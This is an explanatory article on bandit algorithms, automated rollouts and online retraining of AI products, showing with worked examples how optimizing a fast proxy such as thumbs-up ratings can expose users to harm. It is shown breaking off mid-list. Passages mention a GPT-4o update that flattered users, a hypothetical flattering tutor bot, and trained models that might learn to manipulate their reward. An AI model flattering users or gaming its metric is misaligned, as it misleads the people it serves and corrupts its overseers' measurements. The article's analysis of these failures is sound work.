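# Adaptive experiments that optimize the wrong objective: bandits, automated rollouts and AI deployment

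## What is an adaptive experiment, and what does it optimize?

An adaptive experiment tests two or more versions of a product, and the results so far influence which version the next users receive. Online companies run them to choose advertisements, headlines, page layouts and recommendations. Developers of AI products use closely related methods to decide which language model should answer a question, or to adjust a model's behaviour in response to users' reactions.

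All of these methods decide which version people get using a metric that can be measured quickly, such as clicks, purchases or thumbs-up ratings. That metric is rarely what the company or the user ultimately cares about. If it is a poor proxy, the experiment can give more and more people the worse version while its results appear to improve.

### From fixed shares to shifting shares

In an ordinary A/B test, which is not adaptive, a company randomly assigns users in fixed shares to two or more versions, called arms, and compares the results at the end. Suppose a news site tests two headlines, not yet knowing that readers click on headline A 10% of the time and on headline B 15% of the time. If 10,000 readers visit during the test and half see each headline, the site gets about 250 fewer clicks than if everyone had seen B. The clothing retailer Stitch Fix (2020) described this loss as an opportunity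 cost that lasts for the whole A/B test when it explained why it had added other methods to its experimentation platform.

A bandit algorithm reduces the loss by sending a larger share of users, as results come in, to the arms that seem to earn the most reward, while still trying the others. The reward is the number the algorithm receives after each choice, here 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) describe a gambler who faces a machine with several levers and can learn what each one pays only by pulling it.

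The gambler has to divide her pulls between exploitation, which means choosing the lever with the best record so far, and exploration, which means trying a lever that looks worse or is unfamiliar to learn about it. Exploitation alone can go badly wrong. Russo and colleagues simulated three levers with true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and a "greedy" rule that always picks the lever with the highest estimated rate. If the worst lever happens to succeed on its first two tries, its estimate rises above the starting estimate of 0.5 for untried levers. Because its true rate is 0.7, its estimate will probably stay above 0.5, so the rule keeps picking it and may never discover the better levers.

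Researchers judge bandit algorithms by their regret, the reward lost by not using the best arm from the start. Over $T$ users it is

$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^{*}-\mu_{a_t}\right),$$

where $\mu^{*}$ is the average reward of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average reward of the arm that user $t$ received. In the headline example each reader who sees A adds 0.05 to the total, and 5,000 such readers add 250. The unit is the click. A reader who clicks on B, finds the article worthless and wishes she had not bothered adds nothing to regret in this technical sense.

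### Thompson sampling, one update at a time

Thompson sampling is the bandit algorithm that matters most for what follows. It gives each arm a share of traffic equal to the current probability that the arm is the best. Thompson proposed it in 1933 for clinical trials with two treatments.

For yes-or-no rewards the rule needs only two numbers per arm: $\alpha_k$, which is one plus the successes of arm $k$, and $\beta_k$, which is one plus its failures. Together they define a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates between 0 and 1 that narrows as evidence accumulates. For each new user the algorithm does the following:

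1. It draws a plausible success rate for every arm, $\hat\theta_k \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha_k,\beta_k)$.
2. It shows the user the arm $x$ with the highest draw.
3. It observes the reward $r$, either 0 or 1, and updates that arm alone: $(\alpha_x,\beta_x)\leftarrow(\alpha_x+r,\ \beta_x+1-r)$.

Before anyone has seen the two headlines, both start at Beta(1,1), a flat curve on which every success rate is equally plausible, so each has a 50% chance of being shown. If the first reader sees B and clicks, B moves to Beta(2,1) and A stays at Beta(1,1). The probability that B is the better headline is then two thirds, and so is the chance that the next reader sees it. If the first reader sees B and doesn't click, B moves to Beta(1,2) and both probabilities fall to one third.

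The shares fluctuate less with more data, but they still move well before the evidence is strong. If 100 readers have seen each headline and A has 10 clicks to B's 15, the probability that B is better is about 85%, so B gets about 85% of the next readers. The difference would not yet be significant in a conventional test.

How often Thompson sampling chooses an arm also depends on how much data there is on that arm. In an example from Russo and colleagues, one arm has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 tries, a second 400 times in 1,000, and a third twice in five. Thompson sampling chooses the first arm about 82% of the time, the second roughly 0%, and the third about 18%. The second and third have the same 40% success rate, but of the two, only the third might still turn out to be the best arm.

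Commercial products closely follow this method. Statsig, which sells experimentation software, offers a bandit called Autotune. According to Statsig's *Autotune Methodology*, a version with a 60% probability of being best receives 60% of the traffic, and the system recomputes the probabilities every hour. In *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025), OpenAI announced that it was buying the company and said that Statsig's platform already played a central role in how OpenAI shipped products. The announcement did not mention Autotune, so the purchase is not evidence that OpenAI uses bandits to choose between versions of ChatGPT.

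### Three further changes to the design

An ordinary bandit looks for the one arm that earns the most reward across all users. Statsig illustrates the drawback with a landing page that shows a flag to visitors from the United States and Canada. If the American flag earns the most clicks overall, Canadians see it too. A contextual bandit uses information about the user or the situation to learn which arm earns the most reward in each context. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) presents such a method for the news module on Yahoo's front page. Tested on a record of more than 33 million events, the method earned 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored the context.

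The same idea applies to language models, with the prompt as the context and the available models as the arms. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a router under the conditions of a live product, where the operator learns how the chosen model did but not what the others would have answered. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) goes further, allowing feedback on only a small fraction of prompts. Bandits have many other uses with language models. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) reviews more than 100 papers, including work on bandits that select tools or control how a model generates text.

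A phased rollout changes the size of a release instead of the match between users and versions. The company gives a new version to a small share of users, looks at the results, and decides whether to continue, pause or withdraw. Apple's App Store offers a fixed seven-day schedule, and Google Play lets developers set their own. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, automated the decision. The company first picks a metric $Y$, a budget $B$ (a negative number, the largest loss it will accept) and a tolerance $\delta$. The cost of stage $t$ is the total effect of the new version on the users who received it,

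$$r_t=\sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}_t}\bigl(Y_{i,t}(1)-Y_{i,t}(0)\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal{T}_t$ is the group with the new version, $Y(1)$ is a user's outcome with it and $Y(0)$ the outcome the same user would have had without it. Nobody can observe both, so the algorithm estimates the difference. It then enlarges the release as fast as it can, up to half of all users, while keeping $P(R_T>B)\ge 1-\delta$, where $R_T$ is the sum of the costs over all stages. With a budget of 1,000 lost purchases and a tolerance of 5%, for instance, the release has at least a 95% chance of staying within budget. The guarantee covers purchases. Harm that does not show up in $Y$ uses up none of the budget.

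In all the designs so far the arms themselves stay fixed. Online reinforcement learning removes that limit: the developer converts users' reactions into rewards and changes the model's internal weights so that it earns more of them. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simple version from the code editor Cursor, whose Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept with probability $p$, the expected reward of showing the suggestion is

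$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

so training pushes the model to make suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance and to withhold the rest. The reward Cursor actually used was more complicated. The company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each new version and collect the reactions for the next round of training.

### Why companies use these methods

The strongest argument for bandits is that fewer users receive a version that scores badly. This advantage grows with the number of versions, since a fixed test that splits traffic evenly among eight versions sends seven eighths of it to versions that are not the best. Stitch Fix said bandits help most in tests with many versions and in tests with low traffic. Statsig lists two or three versions as typical for an A/B test and four to eight for a bandit.

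Adaptive designs can also save time, but not always. In *Best of Three Worlds* (2024), Fiez, Nassif and colleagues drew on experiments at Amazon and reported that companies are moving to adaptive designs to run more tests at lower cost. But they also warned that algorithms built to minimize regret take significantly longer to identify the best arm with high confidence, because they collect too little data on the other arms. A company that wants an early decision does better with an adaptive design built to find the best arm. *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation* (2025) describes one such design, in which a bandit picks the candidate and a conventional A/B test is then used to confirm it.

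It is also hard to know beforehand whether a bandit will beat the fixed test it replaces. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) proposes ranking candidate algorithms on the logs of finished A/B tests before any of them is used on live users. This helps with choosing an algorithm, but it can't show that the logs recorded the wrong reward.

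All of these benefits are measured by the interim metric, the quickly observed quantity that steers the experiment while it runs. "Fewer users on the worse version" means fewer users on the version with the lower click rate, or whatever else the company chose to count. Spotify left bandits out of Confidence, the experimentation platform it sells, for this reason. Spotify's *What is a Multi-Armed Bandit?* recommends them for headlines and advertisements, where one fast metric captures most of what matters, but argues that in product decisions they ignore everything outside the reward. Spotify competes with Statsig and has an interest in saying so, but the update rule above supports the claim, since $r$ is the only outcome it uses. If a company combines several quantities into $r$ as a weighted sum, that sum becomes the interim metric.

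### Three goals that need not agree

The interim metric is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that the experimenter uses in place of the target outcome the experiment is supposed to improve. This substitution can be easy to miss. In their Yahoo study, Li and colleagues introduce the problem as maximizing user satisfaction in the long run, but then formally define the payoff as 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. That may be a reasonable choice for a news module, but the algorithm will maximize clicks whether or not they reflect long-run satisfaction.

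The platform's target outcome is a long-run business goal, such as subscriptions or revenue over the next few years, but users have their own interests, which may have little to do with either clicks or revenue. For a chatbot that helps students with coursework, the interim metric might be the thumbs-up rating and the business goal renewed subscriptions, while the student's interest is to learn the subject. A bot that writes the essays for students could do well on ratings and renewals while the students learn very little, so optimizing ratings would help the business but not the students. A bot that bluntly corrects mistakes might lose ratings this week and still win renewals because the students pass their exams, so optimizing ratings would hurt both. Evidence that a metric predicts revenue therefore does not settle whether it is good for users.

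Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone uses it as a target. For example, clicks may track readers' interest fairly well when nobody selects headlines for them, but much less well once a system has picked the few most-clicked headlines from hundreds.

In the worst case, the arm that raises the proxy lowers the target, even though the two are positively correlated across users. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

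### Who decides what

People often describe all of this as "the algorithm optimizing engagement", which blurs three different loops between users' reactions and the product.

| Loop | What changes without a further human decision | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm reallocates traffic | The share of users on each arm | The arms, the reward, the stopping rule, and whether to step in |
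| People choose a winner from an A/B test | Nothing | The arms, the metrics, how to weigh conflicting results, and whether to release |
| A developer retrains the model on users' reactions | The model's weights, and so its behaviour | The reward, the checks before each release, and when to change either |

With Autotune, people set a threshold between 80% and 99% and the length of an initial period in which every version gets equal traffic. Once one version's probability of being best reaches the threshold, the software sends all traffic to it. In an A/B test, people decide which version to roll out. They can consider ratings, complaints and expert opinion together, but they can also get it wrong, as OpenAI did in 2025 with an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. With retraining, unlike the other two methods, nobody has to write the new version, so it can include suggestions and habits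 that no designer proposed testing.

The attention people can give each decision varies a great deal. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrained its coding model Composer on users' responses, tested each new version and released it if the results were good, as often as every five hours. A phased rollout can belong to either of the first two rows of the table. If managers review each stage, they choose the share of users who get the new version. Under the method of Li, Mao and Bojinov, the algorithm sets that share, and people choose the metric, the budget and the tolerance.

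Real products mix the loops. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, a router sent each question to a faster or a more deliberate model, and OpenAI continuously trained it on signals that included when users switched models, which responses they preferred and measured correctness. OpenAI did not describe the router as a bandit. In December 2025 OpenAI withdrew it from the free plan and the cheaper Go plan. The Decoder relayed OpenAI's explanation that these users preferred the standard chat experience, while Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed the change to cost-cutting. On either account, people at OpenAI made that decision.

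## How does shifting traffic turn a bad metric into harm?

If the arm with the better interim metric is also the more harmful one, a bandit exposes more people to harm than a fixed test would, and it may provide very little information about that harm.

### A worked example

Suppose a company tests two versions of an AI assistant on 100,000 new users a day for 14 days. Version A gets a thumbs-up from 60% of its users and seriously harms 2 in 10,000, for instance with dangerous medical advice. Version B gets a thumbs-up from 62% and seriously harms 3 in 10,000. Giving 10,000 users B instead of A therefore causes one more case of harm on average. Suppose also that the company eventually hears of every case but uses only the ratings to decide how many users get each version.

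The company could give B to a fixed 5% of users, split users evenly, or use Thompson sampling with an even start and one update a day. Under Thompson sampling, each version has 50,000 users on the first day. The standard error of the difference in ratings, which is the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times0.40}{50{,}000}+\frac{0.62\times0.38}{50{,}000}}\approx 0.00308.$$

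The expected difference of 0.02 is about 6.5 standard errors (z ≈ 6.5), where 2 usually counts as significant. The probability that A has the better rating is then below one in ten billion, so practically everyone gets B from day 2. By the end, B has had 50,000 users on day 1 and 100,000 on each of the next 13 days, or 1,350,000 in total, while A still has 50,000.

For a rare harm with rates $h_A$ and $h_B$ and with $n_A$ and $n_B$ users on the two versions, the strength of the evidence is approximately

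$$z=\frac{h_B-h_A}{\sqrt{h_A/n_A+h_B/n_B}}.$$

For the bandit this gives $0.0001/\sqrt{0.0002/50{,}000+0.0003/1{,}350{,}000}\approx1.5$. The table compares the three designs. "Extra people harmed" is the number of cases beyond the 280 expected if everyone had received A. The last column gives the chance that the difference in harm is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Design | Users on A | Users on B | Extra people harmed | Expected z for harm | Chance of a significant result |
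|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test, 5% on B | 1,330,000 | 70,000 | 7 | 1.5 | 32% |
| Fixed test, even split | 700,000 | 700,000 | 70 | 3.7 | 96% |
| Thompson sampling | 50,000 | 1,350,000 | 135 | 1.5 | 34% |

The bandit causes about 19 times as much extra harm as the 5% test but provides no better evidence of it, because the smaller group limits the precision of the comparison. The bandit's 50,000 users on A produce about ten cases of harm, a number that chance can easily move by three in either direction. Adding another million users to B would not make that count more precise. Extra harm rises in proportion to B's share of traffic, while the evidence is strongest when B has about 55% and weakens toward either extreme, where the 5% test and the bandit lie.

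The even split gives better evidence but leads to 70 extra cases. If the company could wait about 87 days, a 5% test could reach the same z of 3.7 with 43 extra cases.

The fixed tests protect users only if someone checks the harm data before the release. On ratings alone, the 5% test also favours B, with a z above 10. A company that looked only at ratings would release B to everyone on day 15 and harm ten extra people a day from then on. But the fixed test leaves time to check the harm data before day 15, while the bandit in effect releases B on day 2, when the two versions together have harmed about 25 people.

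If the harm rates are swapped, so that A harms 3 users in 10,000 and B harms 2, B is better on both ratings and harm, and users the bandit moves to B are better off on average. Compared with leaving everyone on A, the 5% test spares 7 people from harm, the even split 70 and the bandit 135. The bandit is clearly the best of the three designs for the people in the experiment, though it leaves the company with weak evidence that B reduces harm (z about 1.3). The algorithm behaves the same way in both cases because it receives the same ratings.

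Harms this rare can plausibly accompany good ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads users to form distorted beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe form appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average.

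Ratings were well below average for conversations that showed a user had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often with signs of regret, but above average for conversations that showed a user had come to believe something false. Thumbs-up ratings may therefore reflect only the harms that users recognize.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, using imperfect classifiers. They could not tell how the same users would have rated a different answer, and they compared conversations rather than versions of Claude. Their result therefore does not show that a version with better ratings would do more harm.

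### Why correlation across users does not validate a reward

A bandit controls only which arm users get, not who the users are. The common check on a proxy, whether users who score high on it also score high on the target, is therefore the wrong comparison for a bandit.

Take the coursework chatbot again. Half of the students are keen and half are casual, and the company tests a strict version against a flattering one:

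| | Strict version: thumbs-up | Strict version: pass the exam | Flattering version: thumbs-up | Flattering version: pass the exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen students | 80% | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| Casual students | 40% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| All students | 60% | 50% | 70% | 40% |

Keen students are more likely both to rate the bot well and to pass. If ratings and exam results are otherwise unrelated, the pass rate is 51% among students who gave a thumbs-up and 34% among those who didn't. But a bandit that maximizes ratings would move everyone to the flattering version and reduce the overall pass rate from 50% to 40%. An analyst who compared only the first two pass rates would conclude that ratings are a reasonable proxy for learning.

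The covariance between a proxy $M$ and a target $Y$, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(M,Y)=\underbrace{E[\mathrm{Cov}(M,Y\mid \text{arm})]}_{\text{differences between users}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(E[M\mid \text{arm}],\,E[Y\mid \text{arm}])}_{\text{differences between arms}}.$$

With equal numbers of users on each version, this comes to 0.0400 − 0.0025 = 0.0375. The first term reflects differences between users and is 16 times as large as the second, so the analyst sees a positive total even though only the small negative term matters for choosing between versions. This difference in size is probably typical of online products, since people differ from each other far more than two versions of an app do.

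The name "surrogate paradox" comes from medical statistics, where a surrogate is a quick measurement, such as blood pressure, that stands in for a slow outcome, such as strokes. *Criteria for surrogate end points* defined the paradox as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the true outcome, yet the treatment makes the true outcome worse. So a proxy can fail even when it causally affects the target. Praise from the flattering bot might motivate students and help them a little, but hurt them more overall because the bot doesn't correct their mistakes. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes conditions that researchers can test on observed data to rule the paradox out. Unlike Simpson's paradox, where a changing mix of users distorts the comparison between arms, the surrogate paradox can occur in a perfectly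 randomized experiment.

### The Thumbtack study

In August 2026, a team at the online marketplace Thumbtack reported what may be a case of this in a working product. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) sets out checks that a company should make before it gives a contextual bandit a quick reward in place of a slow one. One check is whether the arms with the higher average quick reward also have the higher average slow reward.

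They first tried the check on synthetic data, setting the arms' true success rates at even intervals from 0.10 to 0.30. The proxy was each user's true outcome plus some noise and a bonus that depended on the arm, with the largest bonus for the worst arm. The proxy and the target had a rank correlation of +0.77 across users but −1.0 across arms, so the proxy ranked the arms in exactly the reverse order. A policy that maximized the proxy chose the worst arm and did 50% worse than random allocation and 67% worse than the best arm.

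Those two percentages follow from the set-up, in which the worst arm succeeds at a rate of 0.10, random allocation averages 0.20 and the best arm reaches 0.30. They don't measure how large such losses are in practice. A control in which the bonus favoured the best arm is more informative. The correlation across users was +0.80, close to the earlier +0.77, but the correlation across arms was +1.0 and the policy found the best arm. An analyst who saw only the correlations across users could not have told the harmful reward from the good one.

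Lee and colleagues then produced the problem on a public dataset of forest types, without building in a perverse bonus. The seven forest types were the arms, and a classifier's confidence was the proxy. They trained the classifier with increasing weight on rare types, a routine correction for unbalanced data. With no extra weight, the policy that followed the proxy was 50% more accurate than always guessing the most common type. With the most weight, it was 83% less accurate, and the correlation across arms had fallen from +1.0 to −0.82.

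The check across arms can also fail. In an intermediate setting, the policy was already 27% worse than the fixed guess, yet the correlation was still positive both across users (+0.32) and across arms (+0.21). This can happen because a rank correlation summarizes all the arms, while a bandit ends up on the one with the highest reward. If a proxy ranks ten arms correctly except that it puts the worst one on top, the rank correlation is about +0.45, but a bandit would pick the worst arm.

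The real case was a system that sends push notifications. The company had randomly assigned about five message variants, and the target was a conversion (a purchase, booking or similar action) within 30 days. The bandit's reward was a signal from the same day. This signal was positively correlated with conversions across users, but the correlation across message variants was about −0.8, so the reward favoured the messages with the lowest conversion rates. When the researchers measured the reward over a longer window, the correlation across variants became positive.

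Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is weak, calling the deployment an anecdote and reporting a wide interval around the −0.8. Five arms can be ranked in only 120 orders, and 8 of those give −0.8 or lower, so an unrelated reward would look this bad about one time in 15. In a later test, a one-day reward would again have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days, but those messages were nearly tied. The team never randomly assigned users to bandits with different rewards, which would have shown how many conversions the company lost by using the bad reward. Since conversions are the company's goal, the study also provides little evidence about whether users were better off.

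### Checking the arms is harder than it sounds

Five arms are too few for a reliable check, but large companies have archives of past experiments. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) describes how to estimate each past experiment's effects on candidate proxies and on the long-term outcome, then choose the proxy where effects best track effects on the outcome.

Both estimates come from the same people. If chance puts a few more keen students in one group, that group gets better ratings and better exam results even when the two versions are identical. The correlation across users therefore biases the comparison between versions. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, by Bibaut, Ejdemyr and Chou of Netflix (2024), warns that this bias can be large when effects are weak, however many experiments there are, and proposes estimators that remove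 it.

One simple remedy is to split the users of each experiment at random and measure the proxy's effect in one half and the target's in the other. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, did this for 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies at the fashion retailer Zalando. The results partly support judging proxies by their correlation with the target across users, since proxies with higher correlations also tended to track the target better across experiments (the rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.65). Removing the shared error made the ranking of proxies worse, because it discarded useful information but left most of the noise.

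So the correlation across users can help a company shortlist proxies, but it isn't enough to justify using one as a bandit's reward, because even the best of the 69 proxies may favor worse arms in a particular set. A few of the archive's 262 experiments also had so much weight that, for a typical proxy, the whole archive was only about as informative as ten experiments.

### The winner's curse

Chance has almost no effect in the worked example because each of the two arms has 50,000 users. But with many arms and little traffic, the arm that looks best is usually ahead partly by luck, so its measured result overstates its true performance. This is called the winner's curse.

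Suppose two versions both have a true thumbs-up rate of 60%, and each test result is equally likely to be 58% or 62%. Three of the four equally likely combinations contain at least one 62%, so the higher of the two results averages (58 + 62 + 62 + 62)/4 = 61%. Reporting the winner's result therefore overstates its true rate by one percentage point on average, even though both measurements are unbiased.

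Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, give the general reason. If $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_2$ are unbiased estimates of the true averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, then

$$E[\max(\hat\mu_1,\hat\mu_2)]\ \ge\ \max(\mu_1,\mu_2).$$

This follows from Jensen's inequality because the maximum is a convex function. A lucky draw raises the maximum, while an unlucky draw for one arm often leaves it unchanged because the other arm's draw is then the larger one.

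The effect grows with the number of arms. If ten arms all have a true rate of 60% and receive 1,000 ratings each, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, and the highest result is on average 1.54 standard errors above the truth. The winner will show about 62.4%, a false gain of 2.4 points. With 50,000 ratings per arm, the false gain shrinks to about 0.3 points. It also shrinks when the arms really differ, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their paper *The Optimizer's Curse*. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem at Meta, which arises when a company uses one experiment both to choose a version and to estimate its effect.

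The winner's curse distorts the estimate of the winner's performance more than it harms the choice of winner. Suppose the winning arm has a measured rate of 63% and a true rate of 60%, while the best arm has a true rate of 61%. The company overestimates the version it releases by three percentage points but loses only one point by releasing it. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that picking the arm with the highest result limited that loss best, but that the result often needed correcting. One way to correct it is to pick the winner using half of the data and measure its performance on the other half.

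Companies weigh benefits against risks, so an inflated estimate of a benefit can lead them to accept more harm. They may accept a few more complaints in return for a 2.4-point gain in user approval that doesn't exist.

### Goodhart's law, with and without new arms

More data removes the sampling error behind the winner's curse, but not the permanent gap between a metric and what the company wants from it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a metric can break its connection with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. For adaptive experiments, it matters which of these can arise from shifting traffic alone and which require a person or training process to create new arms.

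Regressional Goodhart is the winner's curse with a permanent error instead of a temporary one, and a bandit can produce it on its own. The metric equals the true value plus an error, so the arm with the highest metric tends to have a large error too. Suppose the true values of ten arms have a standard deviation of one point, and the errors are independent of those values and have the same standard deviation. Even with unlimited data, the arm with the best metric will appear 2.2 points better than the average arm but really be 1.1 points better.

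That is disappointing but still a gain. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that whether optimizing a metric yields a gain depends on how the metric's errors are distributed. With normally distributed errors, as in this example, Goodhart's law is weak. If the errors have a heavier tail than the goal, so that a few arms have enormous errors, the metric and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top-scoring arms. A bandit that picks the highest-scoring of many arms would then do worse than one that picks a less extreme arm.

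Extremal Goodhart occurs when the metric takes such extreme values that its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), this is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change can be abrupt. Selection alone is enough to cause it, but a bandit can go only as far as its most extreme arm. If thirty reminders a week would produce many clicks but drive people away, a bandit choosing between one, two and three would never send thirty, but a system that designs its own schedules might.

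Causal Goodhart arises when an intervention raises the metric in a way that doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but optimizing for length produces longer answers that are no better. The flattering tutor is a similar case. A bandit only chooses among the arms people give it, but if one of those arms pads its answers or flatters users, the bandit can shift everyone to it.

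An arm that was harmless in a small test can also have a different effect when it gets more traffic. Manheim and Garrabrant mention that building too many windmills on a windy site can slow the wind. Similarly, an app may please 5% of its users by sending them to a quiet restaurant, but sending everyone there would fill it. In such cases, reallocating traffic breaks the connection between the metric and the goal even though no arm was added.

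Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. The usual example is the possibly apocryphal story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India, which led people to breed cobras. Moving traffic between fixed versions doesn't create such a party, but it can reward one. Publishers who learn that a bandit favours clicks will write headlines to attract them, and those headlines are new arms. Fake clicks on an existing headline would also exploit the metric. A trained model could become the other party if it learned to manipulate the metric. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left this case out because its models were too weak for such strategies, but called it entirely plausible that later models would be capable of them.

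Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example that shows how much difference new arms make. The value of an outcome is the sum of two qualities, $x$ and $y$, neither of which can be negative, and limited resources require $2^x+2^y\le 20$. The total is highest, at about 6.6, when each quality is about 3.3. An optimizer that measures only $x$ puts all its resources there and ends at $x\approx4.25$, $y=0$. This lowers the total from 6 to 4.25 if it started from (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if it started from (2, 2), so optimizing a proxy can still improve on a poor starting point.

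Suppose $x$ is how pleasant a chatbot is, $y$ is how accurate it is, and a bandit has only two versions to choose from, (3, 3) and (3.5, 2). It moves everyone to the more pleasant version, and the total drops from 6 to 5.5. The total falls no further because there are no other versions. But training that keeps generating new versions and rewards only pleasantness can keep reducing accuracy until none is left.

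## Can an adaptive experiment mislead even when its metric is right?

An adaptive experiment can mislead even when its metric is right. Suppose an online shop wants only to sell more and can count every purchase as it happens. Its interim metric is then the same as its target outcome, so the problems with proxies don't arise. A bandit can still send most visitors to the version that sells less and produce figures that seem to confirm that choice. A test that gives each version a fixed share of visitors can also go wrong if an advertising platform decides who sees each version or if the versions learn from each other's users.

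### Too little data on the abandoned arm

Fiez and colleagues describe a marketer who already uses message A and wants to know whether message B does better. To limit her losses, she uses Thompson sampling, which sends most traffic to A after day 8. On day 14 she runs a standard significance test and finds no significant difference, because too few people have seen B for a precise comparison. A shortage of data also hid the extra harm in the earlier worked example, but here it affects the metric the bandit is optimizing.

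The problem also showed up in a simulation based on the logs of a past Amazon experiment, in which one arm was the best every day. Thompson sampling lost less reward than an even split, but it rarely collected enough data to identify that arm with statistical significance.

How much this matters depends on the question. If the shop only wants to know whether a new layout sells to more than 5% of visitors, a bandit that favours the layout collects the right data. *Demonstration Experiments* (2026) finds that such threshold questions are much easier to answer than which arm is best, and that almost any adaptive allocation still allows a sharp answer. But a company that wants to know how far the winner is ahead of the loser also needs data on the loser.

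### Averages that come out too low or too high

Suppose half of all visitors would click on a shop's banner. The shop shows it to one visitor. If she clicks, the shop shows it to a second visitor; otherwise it drops the banner. Half the time, the first visitor doesn't click and the recorded click rate is 0%. Otherwise the rate is 50% or 100%, depending on the second visitor. On average the shop records (0 + 0 + 50 + 100)/4 = 37.5%, although the true rate is 50%. The average is too low because the shop stops collecting data after an unlucky start, so only a lucky start can be corrected by later data.

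*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that this holds for many standard bandit algorithms: each arm's expected average is at or below its true mean. But the result applies only when the arm and the time are both fixed in advance. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) calls the earlier title misleading for practitioners, who often use the data to choose when to stop and which arm to report. Those choices can make the net bias positive. If the shop instead stops when the first visitor clicks, and otherwise shows the banner to one more visitor, the average recorded rate is (100 + 100 + 50 + 0)/4 = 62.5%.

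With thousands of users on every arm these biases are usually small. The next problem doesn't shrink with more data.

### An arm that wins every day and loses overall

Suppose the shop tests versions A and B on 10,000 visitors a day, and B is always one percentage point better. Day 1 is the last day of a sale, so many people buy. On day 2, purchases fall by about half. The shop uses Thompson sampling, starting with an even split and updating once a day.

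| | Visitors on A | Purchases on A | Visitors on B | Purchases on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 5,000 | 500 (10%) | 5,000 | 550 (11%) |
| Day 2 | 500 | 25 (5%) | 9,500 | 570 (6%) |
| Both days | 5,500 | 525 (9.5%) | 14,500 | 1,120 (7.7%) |

After day 1 the probability that B is better is about 95%, so Thompson sampling correctly gives B 95% of the visitors on day 2. But most of B's visitors then come from day 2, the bad day, and most of A's from day 1, the good day, so A has the higher average over both days. This reversal is Simpson's paradox. A's false lead is about four standard errors, so Thompson sampling gives A more than 99.9% of the traffic on day 3.

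If sales stay low, A's average falls to 6.6% by the end of day 3, below B's 7.7%, and the bandit moves the traffic back to B. If sales return to their day 1 level, A's average rises to 9.8% while B's stays at 7.7%, because almost nobody sees B any more. The evidence for A then looks even stronger, although A is the worse version.

An even split on both days would have given 7.5% for A and 8.5% for B. Qin and Russo (2023) explain in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation* that fixed shares protect a test against this kind of drift because each day counts equally towards every arm's average. The marketer in the Amazon case eventually checked her results day by day and found that B had beaten A on most days, even though A led in the running average used to allocate traffic.

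### What happened in Amazon's live tests

To see how often Thompson sampling made such mistakes on real traffic, the Amazon team randomly divided users into two halves and tested the same set of messages in both. Thompson sampling allocated the traffic in one half. In the other, a procedure the team had designed split traffic evenly among the messages and dropped a message only once it was clearly behind.

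In one experiment the second procedure dropped arm 1 after two weeks. By the end of the experiment Thompson sampling was giving arm 1 nearly 100% of the traffic in its half. The daily figures show how this came about:

1. From day 22 to day 25, Thompson sampling gave arm 1 almost no traffic. All the arms did worse on those days. The averages of the other arms fell, while arm 1's stayed where it was because it had hardly any new data.
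2. Arm 1 now looked better by comparison, so it started to get more traffic from day 26.
3. Between days 26 and 30 all the arms improved sharply. Arm 1 was now getting the most traffic, so its average rose the most.
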